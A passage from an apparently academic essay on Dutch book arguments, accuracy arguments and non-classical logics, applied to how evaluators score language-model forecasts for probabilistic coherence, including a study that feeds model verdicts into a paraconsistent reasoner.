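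A defender of single credences will say that these people are making a mistake. Nothing favours red over black, so each colour should get 1/3, which makes red as good a bet as yellow. The other side can reply that the two figures of 1/3 don't mean the same thing, since one comes from counting balls and the other from having no idea. Ranges do have a drawback. The person who pays at most 0.3 would refuse a bet on P at 0.4 and a bet on not-P at 0.4, although buying both would guarantee a profit of 0.2. They would presumably accept the two bets if offered them together, so they miss the profit only when the offers come separately. That seems a much smaller fault than accepting a sure loss. Weatherson uses Dempster and Shafer's theory to show what kind of opponent the Dutch book argument has to convince. He does not endorse the theory, which has trouble explaining how people should revise their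 credences.

### Packages of bets

That opponent also has a principled reason to reject the premise about packages. To someone with the Dempster–Shafer credences, a ticket on red and a ticket on black are each worth nothing alone, but together they are worth about 67p, because they carry a known 2/3 chance of winning £1. Weatherson compares the tickets to compact discs and a compact disc player, each of which is worth more to someone who has the other. If the value of a bet depends on which other bets a person holds, a bookmaker cannot assume that someone who would accept each bet alone would accept them all. Frederic Schick made this objection to Dutch books in 1986.

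The package premise can also fail for people with ordinary credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes someone who has $4 and needs $2 for the bus. They might risk $2 on either of two bets to try to win enough for a newspaper, but they won't take both and risk having to walk. In an example of Hájek's, a man is confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood. She hates him betting on politics, so betting on Labour makes him less confident about her mood.

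The statistician Leonard Savage suggested paying bets in lottery tickets instead of money, which deals with the bus fare problem. Each extra ticket adds the same amount to the chance of a fixed prize, so a ticket is worth the same however many the person already has. But this doesn't answer Schick, because the extra value in the urn case comes from the person's credences and would remain in any currency. The defender also can't simply exclude cases in which bets affect one another. Hájek points out that somebody's only violations of the axioms might occur in those cases, and the argument would then not count against that person.

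Evaluators who use guaranteed profit almost always rely on the package premise. A single bet can exploit a forecaster who is less than certain of something that must happen, but every check on Paleka and colleagues' list compares at least two answers. Their score adds up the profits on separate questions, as does Andrews and Sarkar's. A forecaster who rejects the package premise can agree that the arithmetic is correct but deny that the total measures anything wrong with the forecasts.

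### From a sure loss to a fault in belief

Most people with incoherent credences never meet a bookmaker who knows what those credences are, and they can always refuse to bet. The mere possibility of losing money to such a bookmaker is hardly a reason to avoid incoherence. Hájek compares it to the possibility of dying painfully in Venice, which is hardly a reason not to go there.

Incoherence also makes a sure gain possible. Someone who gives 0.6 to both P and not-P loses $0.20 by buying a $1 ticket on each for $0.60, but gains $0.20 by selling both at that price. In general, reversing every bet in a Dutch book turns the sure loss into a sure gain. Hájek calls the reversed set of bets a "Czech book". If the possibility of a sure loss shows that a person should obey the axioms, the possibility of a sure gain seems to show that they should break them.

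His solution, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, is to assume that people accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones. Schwarz also states the theorem this way, with the person buying at any price up to their credence and selling at any price at or above it. Someone with coherent credences of 0.5 and 0.5 will then buy both tickets at $0.40 each, and so can also make a sure gain of $0.20. But only incoherent people can suffer a sure loss, so the comparison again favours coherence.

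Even so, a financial loss is a practical problem, and the argument's conclusion is supposed to be about belief. Hájek cites David Christensen's example of "Bayesian Thought Police" who torture everyone who violates the probability axioms. The victims would have an excellent reason to become coherent, but the torture would not show that anything was wrong with their opinions.

Ramsey's remarks suggest treating the loss as a symptom. He wrote that an incoherent person's choices would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him". Suppose again that someone's credences in P and not-P are both 0.6. They regard $0.60 as a fair price for a ticket on P. Buying it gains them $0.40 if P is true and loses them $0.60 if P is false. Selling a ticket on not-P for $0.40 has the same results, but they refuse, because they think that ticket is worth $0.60. They accept a trade under one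 description and reject the same trade under another. Filbry and colleagues test language models for something similar, by checking whether probabilities attach to events or to descriptions of events. They treat attachment to events as a precondition of coherence, since the axioms apply to events.

Hájek questions whether giving two values to the same thing is logically inconsistent or merely inconstant, like a chef whose cooking varies from night to night. Someone may also fail to notice that the two descriptions are equivalent, since they are different sentences. Mahtani, in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, counts a loss as sure only if it would occur under every interpretation of the claims involved, which brings the argument closer to logic. A bet that water is not H₂O is bound to lose, but not because of its logical form, so on her account a person who accepts it need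 not be incoherent.

Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, objects that Ramsey's approach still puts the fault in the wrong place. If a being with beliefs but no preferences were more confident in P than in "P or Q", its beliefs would be defective even though it had no choices to make inconsistently. Christensen therefore replaces the claim that people will bet at certain odds with a claim about justification. A credence of 2/3 in P "sanctions as fair" a bet at odds of 2 to 1, whether or not the believer wants to bet. A set of odds is defective if someone could work out how to inflict a sure loss at those odds without knowing any facts about the world. If one set of beliefs sanctions all of those odds, the beliefs are defective too.

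### The charge of begging the question

Patrick Maher replied to Christensen in 1997. Weatherson explains that for some credences of the Dempster–Shafer kind, no trade that is fair by those credences leads to a sure loss. Christensen therefore also needs the premise that two trades that are each fair are also fair together. But anyone who thinks the value of a ticket on black depends on whether they already hold a ticket on red will reject this premise for the same reason they deny that probabilities are additive, so the premise assumes the conclusion. Christensen later limited his argument to "simple agents", who care only about money and value every dollar equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that a simple agent's losses come from its beliefs and preferences together, so they don't show that the same beliefs are defective in everyone.

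Maher preferred to start from rules about preference, and he used the urn to defend one of them. Suppose people must say in advance whether they would bet on red or on yellow if the ball turns out not to be black. In one version they get nothing if it is black, and in the other they get £1. They can't control whether the ball is black, so they should make the same choice in both versions. Maher thought this ruled out the popular preferences about the urn, because the two versions are the original pairs of bets presented in stages.

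Weatherson accepts that people should choose the same way in both staged versions, but he argues that staging the choice makes a difference. The original bet on "red or black" depends on the person's credence in "red or black", which is 2/3. In the staged version, the person considers black and red separately and has zero credence in each. The two presentations are equivalent only if the credence in "red or black" equals the sum of the credences in red and in black, so Maher's argument also begs the question.

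Christensen anticipated part of this. He noted that his link between credences and fair odds is the one used in expected-utility theory, which already requires coherent credences. He answered that someone who knows nothing about probability theory can still see that a credence of 2/3 goes with odds of 2 to 1. He described his argument as intuitive support rather than conclusive proof, and compared it to other cases where we defend a formal theory of reasoning by showing that it coheres with our more specific intuitions.

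This matters for the claim that evaluators are foundationalists. An evaluator who follows Christensen defends the probability axioms on the grounds that they fit well with judgements about bets, which is a coherentist defence. Circularity is less damaging here than in a proof, because the axioms and the judgements are supposed to support each other. But this defence will not persuade someone who has different judgements about the urn. An evaluator who instead says that additivity is obvious and needs no argument treats it as a basic belief. The Dutch book argument doesn't force either position on the evaluator, or provide a neutral starting point that would make the choice unnecessary.

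### The defence from accuracy

Christensen also mentioned an approach Jim Joyce was then developing that doesn't use bets. It measures how far credences are from the truth and shows that incoherent credences are further away than they need to be. For example, a forecaster who gives 0.5 to P and 0.6 to not-P could have been closer to the truth by giving 0.45 and 0.55.

| Outcome | Total squared error, 0.5 and 0.6 | Total squared error, 0.45 and 0.55 |
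|---|---|---|
| P is true | 0.610 | 0.605 |
| P is false | 0.410 | 0.405 |

The coherent answers reduce the total error by 0.005 whichever way the question resolves. The forecaster can work this out without learning anything about P. The geometrical proof of de Finetti's theorem extends the result to every incoherent forecast, because the nearest coherent forecast is closer to every possible outcome. Error is also a more plausible defect in a belief than a lost bet. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, acknowledges that betting arguments connect beliefs to preferences, which do not clearly belong to the study of knowledge and justification. The accuracy argument does not rely on that connection.

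The argument does assume a way of measuring error. It fails if error is the gap between each answer and the truth rather than the square of that gap, because any change to the two answers that reduces the total error in one outcome raises it by the same amount in the other.

Squares are usually preferred because they reward honest forecasts, but this reason depends on weighting the two outcomes by a credence and 1 minus that credence, which again assumes Negation Coherence. A forecaster who used credences of 0.5 in P and 0.6 in not-P as the weights would expect the smallest squared error on P from reporting about 0.45, not 0.5. There are other reasons to prefer squares, such as the view that a single error of 0.2 is worse than two errors of 0.1. That view is reasonable, but it is about what matters in accuracy, and the probability axioms do not imply it.

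The argument also assumes that the two outcomes in the table are the only ones. A forecaster might give 0.3 to one candidate winning and 0.5 to somebody else winning, because the election may not take place. Moving to 0.4 and 0.6 reduces the total error by 0.02 if anyone wins. If the election never happens, neither event occurs, and the same move raises the error from 0.34 to 0.52. The original answers were therefore needlessly inaccurate only if the evaluator excludes that third outcome. The argument also needs a single number for each credence, because a squared error can't be calculated from an opinion such as "between 0.3 and 0.7". So the accuracy argument doesn't assume that credences are prices, but it still assumes a fixed list of outcomes, a single number for each credence, and that results should be added across questions.

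### Forecasters that never bet

The profits that Andrews and Sarkar calculate measure only the degree of incoherence, because nobody can trade at the models' probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar do not claim that anyone could collect these profits. They add that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to beliefs.

Ramsey's diagnosis is hard to apply to such a system unless the model has preferences that its answers reveal. Christensen designed his version for believers without preferences, but it still requires beliefs that could be defective. The accuracy argument requires the least, because a stated probability can be far from the truth whether or not anything believes it. An evaluator can therefore call a pair of answers needlessly inaccurate without deciding whether the model has beliefs or preferences.

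But people do act on the answers, and protecting them is a more direct reason for the test. Andrews and Sarkar note that users may trust a model's forecasts to come from a coherent picture of the world. A shop owner might ask whether a supplier will deliver by Friday, get an answer of 60%, and pay $600 for a contract that earns her $1,000 if the goods arrive. In a later session, she might ask whether the supplier will miss the deadline, get 60% again, and pay $600 for insurance that pays $1,000 if the goods don't arrive. She would then have spent $1,200 and would receive $1,000 whether or not the goods arrive. This is a Dutch book, although neither seller was trying to exploit her or knew about the other.

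An evaluator who wants to prevent this doesn't need a theory of rational belief. The contract and the insurance pay in dollars, which can be added together, and the goods either arrive by Friday or they don't. The evaluator's reason is that people shouldn't lose money by following the model's advice, which few would dispute.

But this reason supports a weaker rule than the one evaluators enforce. If the model had answered 40% both times, the owner would have paid at most $400 for each agreement. She might have missed a good deal, but she could not have suffered a sure loss. Answers that sum to less than 1 put sellers at risk. An insurer who used the model's answers to price both agreements would collect $800 and have to pay out $1,000. Buyers need the two probabilities to sum to at most 1. Requiring them to sum to exactly 1 also protects sellers, which makes sense for a model that serves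 both groups, or whose uses the evaluator cannot predict.

A user can also lose more by relying on a coherent model than through a sure loss. Suppose the supplier delivers on time in only 30% of such cases, and a coherent model assigns 90% to delivery and 10% against. The owner might then pay $900 for a contract that earns $300 on average, which is a much larger expected loss than the $200 she lost through incoherence. Concern for users therefore justifies checking for consistency, but not ranking models by consistency alone. When the evidence about the supplier is poor, that concern might also justify preferring a model that answers "between 30% and 70%", because the range would give the owner reason not to pay $600 for either agreement. In their test, Andrews and Sarkar would treat that answer as having the wrong form and ask the model again.

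## The negation check under other logics

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.4 to a claim P and 0.4 to its negation. A bettor buys half of a $1 ticket on each, paying $0.40 in all. If exactly one of the two claims is true, the bettor collects $0.50 and gains $0.10, whichever one it is. The formula that Andrews and Sarkar use gives the same guaranteed profit of 0.1.

The bettor relies on classical logic, the standard logic, in which every statement is either true or false and never both. If P and not-P could both fail to be true, both half-tickets might lose, and the bettor would be down $0.40. Some logicians think this can happen, and others think that a claim and its negation can both be true. An evaluator who agreed with either group would have to score the same answers differently than a classical evaluator would.

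### Gaps and gluts

*Probability and nonclassical logic* (Williams 2013) describes a colour swatch, Patchy, on the borderline between red and orange. Under classical logic's law of excluded middle, "Patchy is red or Patchy is not red" is a logical truth, so standard probability theory requires a credence of 1 in it. But many people doubt that there is any fact about whether Patchy is red. They may prefer to say that "Patchy is red" is neither true nor false, which philosophers call a truth-value gap.

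A truth-value glut is a sentence that is both true and false. The usual example is the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true." If it is true, then it is not true, and if it is not true, then things are as it describes, so it is true. Some philosophers, notably Graham Priest, conclude that the liar sentence and its negation are both true. Classical logic cannot allow even one glut, because it lets a contradiction imply every other statement. Logics in which a contradiction does not have this consequence are called paraconsistent.

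People can also use gaps and gluts without believing that the world contains any. *Probabilities with Gaps and Gluts* (Klein, Majer and Rafiee Rad, 2020) starts from a logic that Nuel Belnap and Michael Dunn developed for reasoning with imperfect information. A database may contain no evidence about a claim, or one report for it and another against it. Either way, its users still want to draw sensible conclusions about other matters.

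The simplest way to allow for gaps or gluts is to add a third truth status, O for "other", to T and F. The logician Stephen Kleene's "strong" tables then give the status of compound sentences.

| A | B | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | T | T |
| T | O | O | T |
| T | F | F | T |
| O | O | O | O |
| O | F | F | O |
| F | F | F | F |

The order of A and B makes no difference. Negation swaps T and F but leaves O unchanged. If "Patchy is red" has status O, then so do "Patchy is not red" and "Patchy is red or Patchy is not red".

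### Ideal credences

The tables don't specify how confident to be in a sentence with status O. Williams approaches this by asking what credence someone who knew everything would have. The ideal credence is 1 for a true sentence and 0 for a false one, but there are at least three candidates for a sentence with status O.

| Logic | T | O | F | Meaning of O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kleene | 1 | 0 | 0 | Neither true nor false |
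| LP | 1 | 1 | 0 | Both true and false |
| Symmetric | 1 | ½ | 0 | Half-true |

Each candidate gives a different logic if a conclusion follows from a premise when the conclusion's ideal credence is never lower than the premise's. Excluded middle is not a logical truth in Kleene's logic. It is one in LP, Priest's "logic of paradox", but a contradiction does not imply everything there. Neither classical principle holds in symmetric logic.

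An evaluator who adds a third status besides true and false also has to decide what it means for belief. Bradley (2017), in *Nonclassical Probability and Convex Hulls*, says there is some flexibility, and that a perfectly informed person might believe to degree 0, ½ or 1 that someone of middling height is tall. Williams reports that Tim Maudlin applies Kleene's logic to the paradoxes but denies that the middle status gives any guidance about what to believe. An evaluator who followed Maudlin could not calculate a score for sentences with that status.

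### Dutch books in any logic

Once the evaluator has chosen the ideal credences, the rest is mathematics. Paris (2001), in *A note on the Dutch Book method*, extended the Dutch book argument to several non-classical logics, including paraconsistent ones. Williams extended it further, to logics with ideal credences between 0 and 1. The result is that a set of credences escapes a Dutch book exactly when it is a weighted average of the ideal credences in the admissible outcomes:

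p(S) = Σ over outcomes ω of c(ω) × v(S, ω)

Here v(S, ω) is the ideal credence in sentence S if outcome ω occurs. The weights c(ω) are nonnegative, sum to 1 and are the same for every sentence. In classical logic v is always 0 or 1, and the formula gives ordinary probabilities.

The geometrical proof of de Finetti's theorem also covers the general case, because it does not require the outcome rows to consist of zeros and ones. An evaluator can therefore keep Andrews and Sarkar's linear program and change only the table of outcomes.

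Milne (2009), in *Betting on Fuzzy and Many-valued Propositions*, points out that a betting argument for a many-valued logic needs payouts that depend on the intermediate truth values. In Williams's version, a $1 ticket on a sentence with status O might pay nothing, $0.50 or $1, depending on the logic. The table applies Andrews and Sarkar's score to two pairs of answers.

| Logic | Ideal credences in P and not-P, apart from (1, 0) and (0, 1) | P and not-P must sum to | Profit from 0.4 and 0.4 | Profit from 0.6 and 0.6 |
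|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | – | Exactly 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Kleene | (0, 0) | At most 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| LP | (1, 1) | At least 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Symmetric | (½, ½) | Exactly 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Gaps and gluts together | (0, 0) and (1, 1) | Anything from 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 |

In Kleene's logic, we would expect answers of 0.4 and 0.4 from someone who thinks P has a 40% chance of being true, a 40% chance of being false and a 20% chance of being a gap. The bettor has no guaranteed profit because both half-tickets lose if P is a gap. The sum also fell below 1 in the earlier example of an election that might not take place, but classical logic can explain that case. "Someone other than Trump will be elected" is not the actual negation of "Trump will be elected", so both can be false. When P is a gap, neither P nor its actual negation is true.

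LP does not help this forecaster. If P is both true and false, both half-tickets pay, and the bettor makes $0.60 instead of $0.10. But LP does protect a forecaster who answers 0.6 for both P and not-P. A bettor could sell this forecaster half a ticket on each for a total of $0.60. Under classical logic the bettor would pay out $0.50, but under LP the bettor might have to pay out $1.

Symmetric logic agrees with classical logic about every pair of answers to P and not-P, but differs on whether "P or not P" is true. Someone who gives P and not-P 0.5 each can give "P or not P" any credence from 0.5 to 1, depending on how likely they think P is to be half-true. If they choose 0.5, a classical evaluator would say that a bettor could buy a ticket on "P or not P" for $0.50 and be certain of collecting $1. A forecaster who rejects classical logic could therefore pass the negation check perfectly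 while badly failing a classical check on "P or not P".

If both gaps and gluts are possible, no pair of answers can fail the check. Even 0.9 for P and 0.8 for its negation pass, because they are a weighted average with weights of 0.7 on a glut, 0.2 on P being only true and 0.1 on P being only false. *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2022) represents each pair as a point in a square, with one coordinate for the support a claim has and the other for the support against it. Strong support for a claim does not limit the support against it.

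The accuracy argument for coherence depends on the logic in the same way. Suppose someone raises their credences in P and not-P from 0.4 each to 0.5 each. If P is true or false, this reduces the total squared error from 0.52 to 0.50. If P is a Kleene gap, the ideal credence in each is 0, and the same change increases the error from 0.32 to 0.50. Williams shows that the accuracy argument works in these logics too, but it supports whichever constraint the list of possible outcomes already implies.

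### The other checks

Most of the ten checks that Paleka and colleagues use do not depend on classical negation. The next table applies Williams's theory to all ten.

| Check | Kleene | LP | Symmetric | Gaps and gluts together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Sum at most 1 | Sum at least 1 | Holds | No limit |
| But | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| ExpEvidence | Fails | Fails | Holds | Fails |
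| Cond and CondCond | Hold | Hold | Fail | Hold |
| AndOr, And, Or | Hold | Hold | Hold | Hold |
| Paraphrase and Consequence | Hold | Hold | Hold | Hold |

The But check requires F(P or Q) to equal F(P) + F(not-P and Q). If P is a Kleene gap and Q is true, then "P or Q" is true and has an ideal credence of 1. P and "not-P and Q" are both gaps with an ideal credence of 0, so the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. Outside Symmetric logic, only the three checks with a negation in their formulas need changing.

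Symmetric logic creates more problems for the checks on conditional probability. Suppose someone is certain that P is half-true, so their credence in P is 0.5. Williams's rule for updating on P multiplies the weight of each outcome by how true P is there, then scales the weights up to sum to 1. Only one outcome has any weight, so updating changes nothing, and the credence in P given P is also 0.5. The Cond check fails because it requires the credence in "P and P", which is 0.5, to equal 0.5 × 0.5, which is 0.25. Williams calls it surprising that the probability of P given P can be less than 1, and this result might reasonably make someone doubt either the rule or the logic.

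The Paraphrase and Consequence checks hold only if "equivalent" and "implies" are defined by the logic in question. A classical evaluator would expect a forecaster to be at least as confident in "Patchy is red or Patchy is not red" as in any other claim. In Kleene's logic, a forecaster can be more confident of having hands than of that claim about Patchy.

Even the AndOr check fails in supervaluationism, a popular theory of vagueness that counts a sentence as true if it is true on every acceptable way of drawing the boundary between red and orange. "Patchy is red or Patchy is not red" is then true, although neither half is. If a forecaster gives 0.4 to each half and 1 to the whole, the AndOr check compares 0.4 + 0.4 with 1 + 0. Williams reports that, for sentences built with "and", "or" and "not", the credences that avoid a Dutch book on this theory are exactly the Dempster–Shafer credences.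 Many people's choices about Ellsberg's urn seem to reflect such credences. The critic who found the Dutch book argument question-begging can therefore cite a Dutch book theorem as well.

### Whether the bets still make sense

Some philosophers object that these bets lose their usual meaning outside classical logic. When a $1 ticket pays either in full or not at all, a credence of 0.4 fixes its average value at $0.40. But a ticket on a claim P that might be half-true has three possible payouts. Its average value depends on how likely P is to be true, half-true and false, and credences in P and not-P don't determine those three probabilities.

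For example, someone might think that P has a 40% chance of being true, a 20% chance of being half-true and a 40% chance of being false. A ticket on P is then worth 0.4 × $1 + 0.2 × $0.50, or $0.50. If this person reports a credence of 0.4, meaning the chance that P is fully true, they would still refuse to sell the ticket for $0.40. The Dutch book in Symmetric logic against credences of 0.4 in P and 0.4 in not-P consists of trades that this person would refuse.

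The critics propose asking for a separate credence in each truth status and calculating the fair price of a bet from all of them. The theorem then applies to the prices. But people could also bet on whether a claim is fully true, with no payout for half-truth, and the same credences can avoid a Dutch book on one kind of bet but not on the other. Suppose someone thinks P is 70% likely to be true and 30% likely to be false, but "P or not P" is 40% likely to be true and 60% likely to be half-true. If a $1 bet pays half for a half-truth, bets on both claims are worth $0.70, and no Dutch book is possible. But if only full truth pays, this person would buy a bet on P for $0.70 and sell one on "P or not P" for $0.40. Whenever P is fully true, so is "P or not P", so they lose at least $0.30.

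Williams (2010), in *Supposition and desire in a non-classical setting*, explicitly treats the link between credence and price as an assumption. Evaluators who use a non-classical logic would have to justify that assumption or ask the model for more than one number. If a model gives only 0.4 for "Patchy is red", evaluators can't tell whether that is its credence that the sentence is fully true or whether it includes some credit for partial truth.

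Klein and colleagues offer a version that separates the possibilities by assigning four numbers to each claim, for pure belief, pure disbelief, uncertainty and conflict. The credence in P is pure belief plus conflict, and the credence in not-P is pure disbelief plus conflict. Answers of 0.4 for P and 0.4 for not-P could come from pure belief and pure disbelief of 0.4 each, with uncertainty of 0.2 and no conflict, or from pure belief, pure disbelief and uncertainty of 0.3 each, with conflict of 0.1.

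But the four numbers must sum to 1, so an evaluator could ask a model for all four and use this rule as a new consistency check. Klein and colleagues explain that the rule reflects a classical view of the four cases, which exclude one another and cover every possibility. They drop classical logic for the claims but keep it for describing the claims' status. This somewhat supports Russell's view that a test of coherence needs a logical framework from outside, although someone could presumably try to build a theory that was non-classical at both levels.

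### The reply from resolution rules

Evaluators of forecasts have a good reply to the complaint that they assume classical logic. Forecasting questions normally come with resolution rules that determine whether the answer counts as yes or no. In Andrews and Sarkar's questions about stock returns, for instance, each boundary belongs to only one range, so a return of exactly zero counts as between 0 and 1 and not between −1 and 0. A forecaster can answer such questions without any view about Patchy.

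An evaluator can also write the negated question as "Will the first question resolve to no?" If the rules allow only yes and no, exactly one of the two questions will resolve to yes. Negation is then classical because of how the questions are set up, so the evaluator doesn't have to claim that every meaningful statement is true or false.

This move has a formal counterpart in logic. *Paraconsistent and paracomplete probabilities* (Borja Macías, Coniglio and Hernández-Tello, 2026) uses a logic that allows gaps and gluts but has an extra symbol for marking individual sentences as reliable. Excluded middle holds for a marked sentence, and a contradiction involving a marked sentence implies every sentence. The paper's example is a mathematical conjecture, which we can be sure is either true or false and not both, even though we may have no idea which. Resolution rules justify marking forecasting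 questions in the same way.

The reply also holds if there is some doubt about the rules. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a question ends in a gap or a glut. The ideal credences in the question and its negation sum to 0 if there is a gap, 2 if there is a glut, and 1 otherwise. The forecaster's two answers must therefore sum to between 0.98 and 1.02. Answers of 0.4 and 0.4 would require at least a 20% chance that the rules fail to give a single answer, which is hard to believe for a question about a stock return.

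If the rules do fail, people might cancel all the bets and refund the money, as in the None outcome for conditional questions. The bettor's profit would then be zero, which differs from losing both half-tickets in a Kleene gap. But an evaluator who included cancellation in the list of outcomes would find a guaranteed profit of zero for every pair of answers, even 0.9 and 0.9, because no set of bets makes money when all of them are refunded. The evaluator therefore has to leave cancellation off the list and ask for the probability of yes *given that the question resolves*. A forecaster who gives yes a probability of 0.4, no 0.4 and cancellation 0.2 should then answer 0.5 and 0.5.

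This reply justifies the negation constraint from outside the answers, using ordinary facts about how someone wrote the questions and how people will apply the rules. An evaluator could be mistaken about either. The reply also covers only the logic, so the use of probability theory still needs its own defence.

### Vague, paradoxical and philosophical questions

Evaluators can usually deal with vagueness by making the question more precise. They could ask whether the light Patchy reflects has a dominant wavelength above a certain figure, or whether a named judge will call the swatch red. A forecaster who gives 0.4 to the judge saying "red" and 0.4 to the judge not saying it has made a mistake, whatever the right theory of colour words is.

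Adding resolution rules to make a vague question precise changes the question. This matters little for a forecast about war if the rules specify a sensible number of deaths. It matters more when people ask a model questions in their own words, since someone who asks whether a recession is coming probably hasn't chosen a definition. If the model gives 0.4 to "There will be a recession" and 0.4 to "There won't be a recession", it might be allowing a 20% chance of a borderline case. Users could misunderstand these answers, and an explanation in words would be better, but we can't use resolution rules to show that the answers are wrong, because the user's question has none. A good score on precise questions is some evidence about how a model handles ordinary ones, but it doesn't settle which constraint the ordinary answers should satisfy.

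Paradoxical questions are less of a problem, because an evaluator loses very little by leaving them out. One example is "Will this question resolve to no?" Whichever answer the person resolving it chooses, the question's wording makes the other answer correct. Forecasters could still try to predict what that person will choose, but the rules don't determine an answer.

Classical negation works normally for some questions that refer to themselves. "Will you give this question a probability below 50%?" has a definite answer as soon as the forecaster responds. A forecaster who gives it 0.3 makes the answer yes, and one who gives it 0.7 makes the answer no. Either could be consistent by giving the negation the remaining probability, but neither would be accurate. The difficulty is that the forecast affects the event.

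The reply is weakest for philosophical questions, because nobody has resolution rules for whether a lie is ever justified or whether there is a fact about Patchy's colour. An evaluator could instead ask what most philosophers will say in a 2030 survey and apply the negation check to that, but the answer would not give the model's own view about lying. To apply the check to the original question, the evaluator has to assume that it has a yes-or-no answer, which some philosophers would dispute.

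Questions about logic itself are the hardest case. Williams imagines someone who gives each of two logics a 50% chance of being right. Suppose some sentence is true in every outcome that one logic allows and false in every outcome that the other allows. A credence of 0.5 in the sentence seems reasonable, but one logic requires a credence of 1 and the other requires 0. This person would fail an evaluation based on either logic. Whether anyone should be open to revising logic is a separate dispute.

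Williams suggests listing every outcome the person regards as possible, including outcomes from different logics. The constraints are then very weak, but they become classical again once the person assumes that one of the classical outcomes holds. An evaluator could therefore ask a model for its probabilities "assuming that this question has a yes-or-no answer" and require those to sum to 1. A separate question could ask how likely the assumption is. This approach would test the model's consistency without penalizing it for doubting excluded middle.

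### Putting a language model's verdicts into a paraconsistent logic

Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, used a logic with gaps and gluts to work with inconsistent models instead of penalizing them. They asked a model separately whether it could verify each claim and whether it could refute it. The model had to end its answer to the first question with "VERIFIED" or "CANNOT VERIFY" and its answer to the second with "REFUTED" or "CANNOT REFUTE". They repeated each question and took the majority verdict.

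A claim counts as true if the model verifies it and doesn't refute it, and as false if the model refutes it and doesn't verify it. It is a glut if the model does both and a gap if the model does neither. In one example of a gap, the model could neither verify nor refute that America was discovered in 1492. Its response was that the date is accurate within the history of European exploration, but that indigenous peoples and Norse explorers had been there earlier.

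Allen and colleagues tested this on 400 question-and-answer pairs from GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, and 400 from SimpleQA, which contains short factual questions. Half of the proposed answers were correct. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and, for each, a smaller model from the same family. Newer models have since overtaken all of them. For comparison, the researchers also asked each model, in a single question, whether the answer was correct.

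The table gives the macro F1 score, which averages a model's performance on right and wrong answers and has a maximum of 1. With two questions, the score covers only the pairs that were neither gluts nor gaps.

| Test | Models | F1, one question | F1, two questions | Gluts | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Larger | 0.633 | 0.699 | 30.1% | 11.0% |
| GPQA | Smaller | 0.559 | 0.608 | 29.9% | 19.7% |
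| SimpleQA | Larger | 0.657 | 0.736 | 31.0% | 10.6% |
| SimpleQA | Smaller | 0.570 | 0.624 | 30.1% | 20.0% |

Asking two questions raised the F1 score by about 0.06 on average, but the models then gave no definite verdict on 41% to 50% of the pairs. It also took about twice as much computing. The comparison favors the two-question method, because skipping uncertain pairs usually improves a model's score on the rest. A fairer comparison would let the single-question models skip their least confident answers too. Allen and colleagues reply that confidence scores from language models are unreliable, and that their method shows whether a model's answers conflict or it lacks the information to answer. That distinction is useful, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from skipping hard questions.

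The balance of gluts and gaps varied widely between developers. On SimpleQA, with one style of prompt, the GPT models produced gluts 59% of the time and almost no gaps, while the Claude models produced gluts 20% of the time and gaps 30% of the time.

Allen and colleagues describe the gluts as genuine inconsistency in the models' knowledge, but the prompts may have caused some of them. In the step-by-step analysis version, Allen and colleagues tell the model in the verification prompt that its goal "is not to find fault", and in the refutation prompt they tell it to build "an affirmative case" against the answer. A person who followed both instructions might well argue for each side in turn. Andrews and Sarkar found that a single irrelevant remark could greatly increase incoherence, so opposing instructions could easily have a large effect.

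An evaluator who accepts classical logic should also treat gluts and gaps differently. The benchmark treats every proposed answer as either right or wrong, so a model that both verifies and refutes one has made at least one mistake. But if the model can do neither, its verdicts may just reflect ignorance. "CANNOT VERIFY" does not mean a credence of 0, so translating the verdicts into zeros and ones and running the negation check would wrongly count the gaps as errors.

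The researchers then connected the model to a program that reasons in a paraconsistent logic. Whenever the program needs the status of a basic claim, it queries the model and stores the verdict permanently. It works out compound claims from the stored verdicts. Allen and colleagues prove that the logic remains sound (it proves only valid inferences) and complete (it can prove all of them). The proof does not require the model to be right about anything, because a valid inference holds under every assignment of truth values to the basic claims, and the model supplies one such assignment.

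The program never asks the model about "not P". Instead, it swaps the two verdicts about P, so that refuting P counts as verifying "not P". The model might give different verdicts if asked about "not P" directly. The program can record that a model contradicts itself about a claim, but it can't detect the inconsistency that the usual negation check looks for, because it assumes that the model's answers about P and "not P" are consistent.

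For a demonstration, Allen and colleagues wrote a database of 28 rules and 200 facts about medicines. They made some of the rules false on purpose, such as the rule that benzodiazepines (sedatives such as Valium) are not addictive. The program derived 712 further claims and checked them with GPT-4o. It found 92 gluts, where the database supported a claim and the model refuted it. Twenty-five of these were claims that a particular opioid is not addictive, one for each opioid in the database. In classical logic, any one of these contradictions would have implied every statement about every drug. The paraconsistent program kept the contradictions separate, so users could see which claims were in dispute and keep using the rest.

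This is a practical advantage, although the errors were planted and the total of 92 does not show how many the program missed. The gluts here were disagreements between a database and a model, so an evaluator who accepts classical logic could have found them by comparing the two sources, and would conclude that one of them was wrong. The paraconsistent logic is useful when someone has to keep using the database before it has been corrected.

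One of the two gaps was the claim that aspirin is safe for the heart. The model neither verified nor refuted it, which Allen and colleagues attribute to real ambiguity in medicine, since low doses protect some people's hearts but can cause bleeding in others. A doctor could remove much of the ambiguity by specifying the dose, the patient and what counts as safe. This would make the claim much more like a forecasting question with resolution rules, and an evaluator would then have good reason to expect the model's probabilities for the claim and its negation to sum to 1.

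## Coherence for a reasoner with limited computing power

Someone who accepts classical logic but hasn't worked out the 87,653rd digit of π will probably give a probability of 0.1 to the claim that it is a 7 and 0.9 to the claim that it isn't. These answers pass the negation check, but they are incoherent if the probability axioms require certainty in every mathematical truth, because one of the two claims is a mathematical truth and should get a probability of 1.

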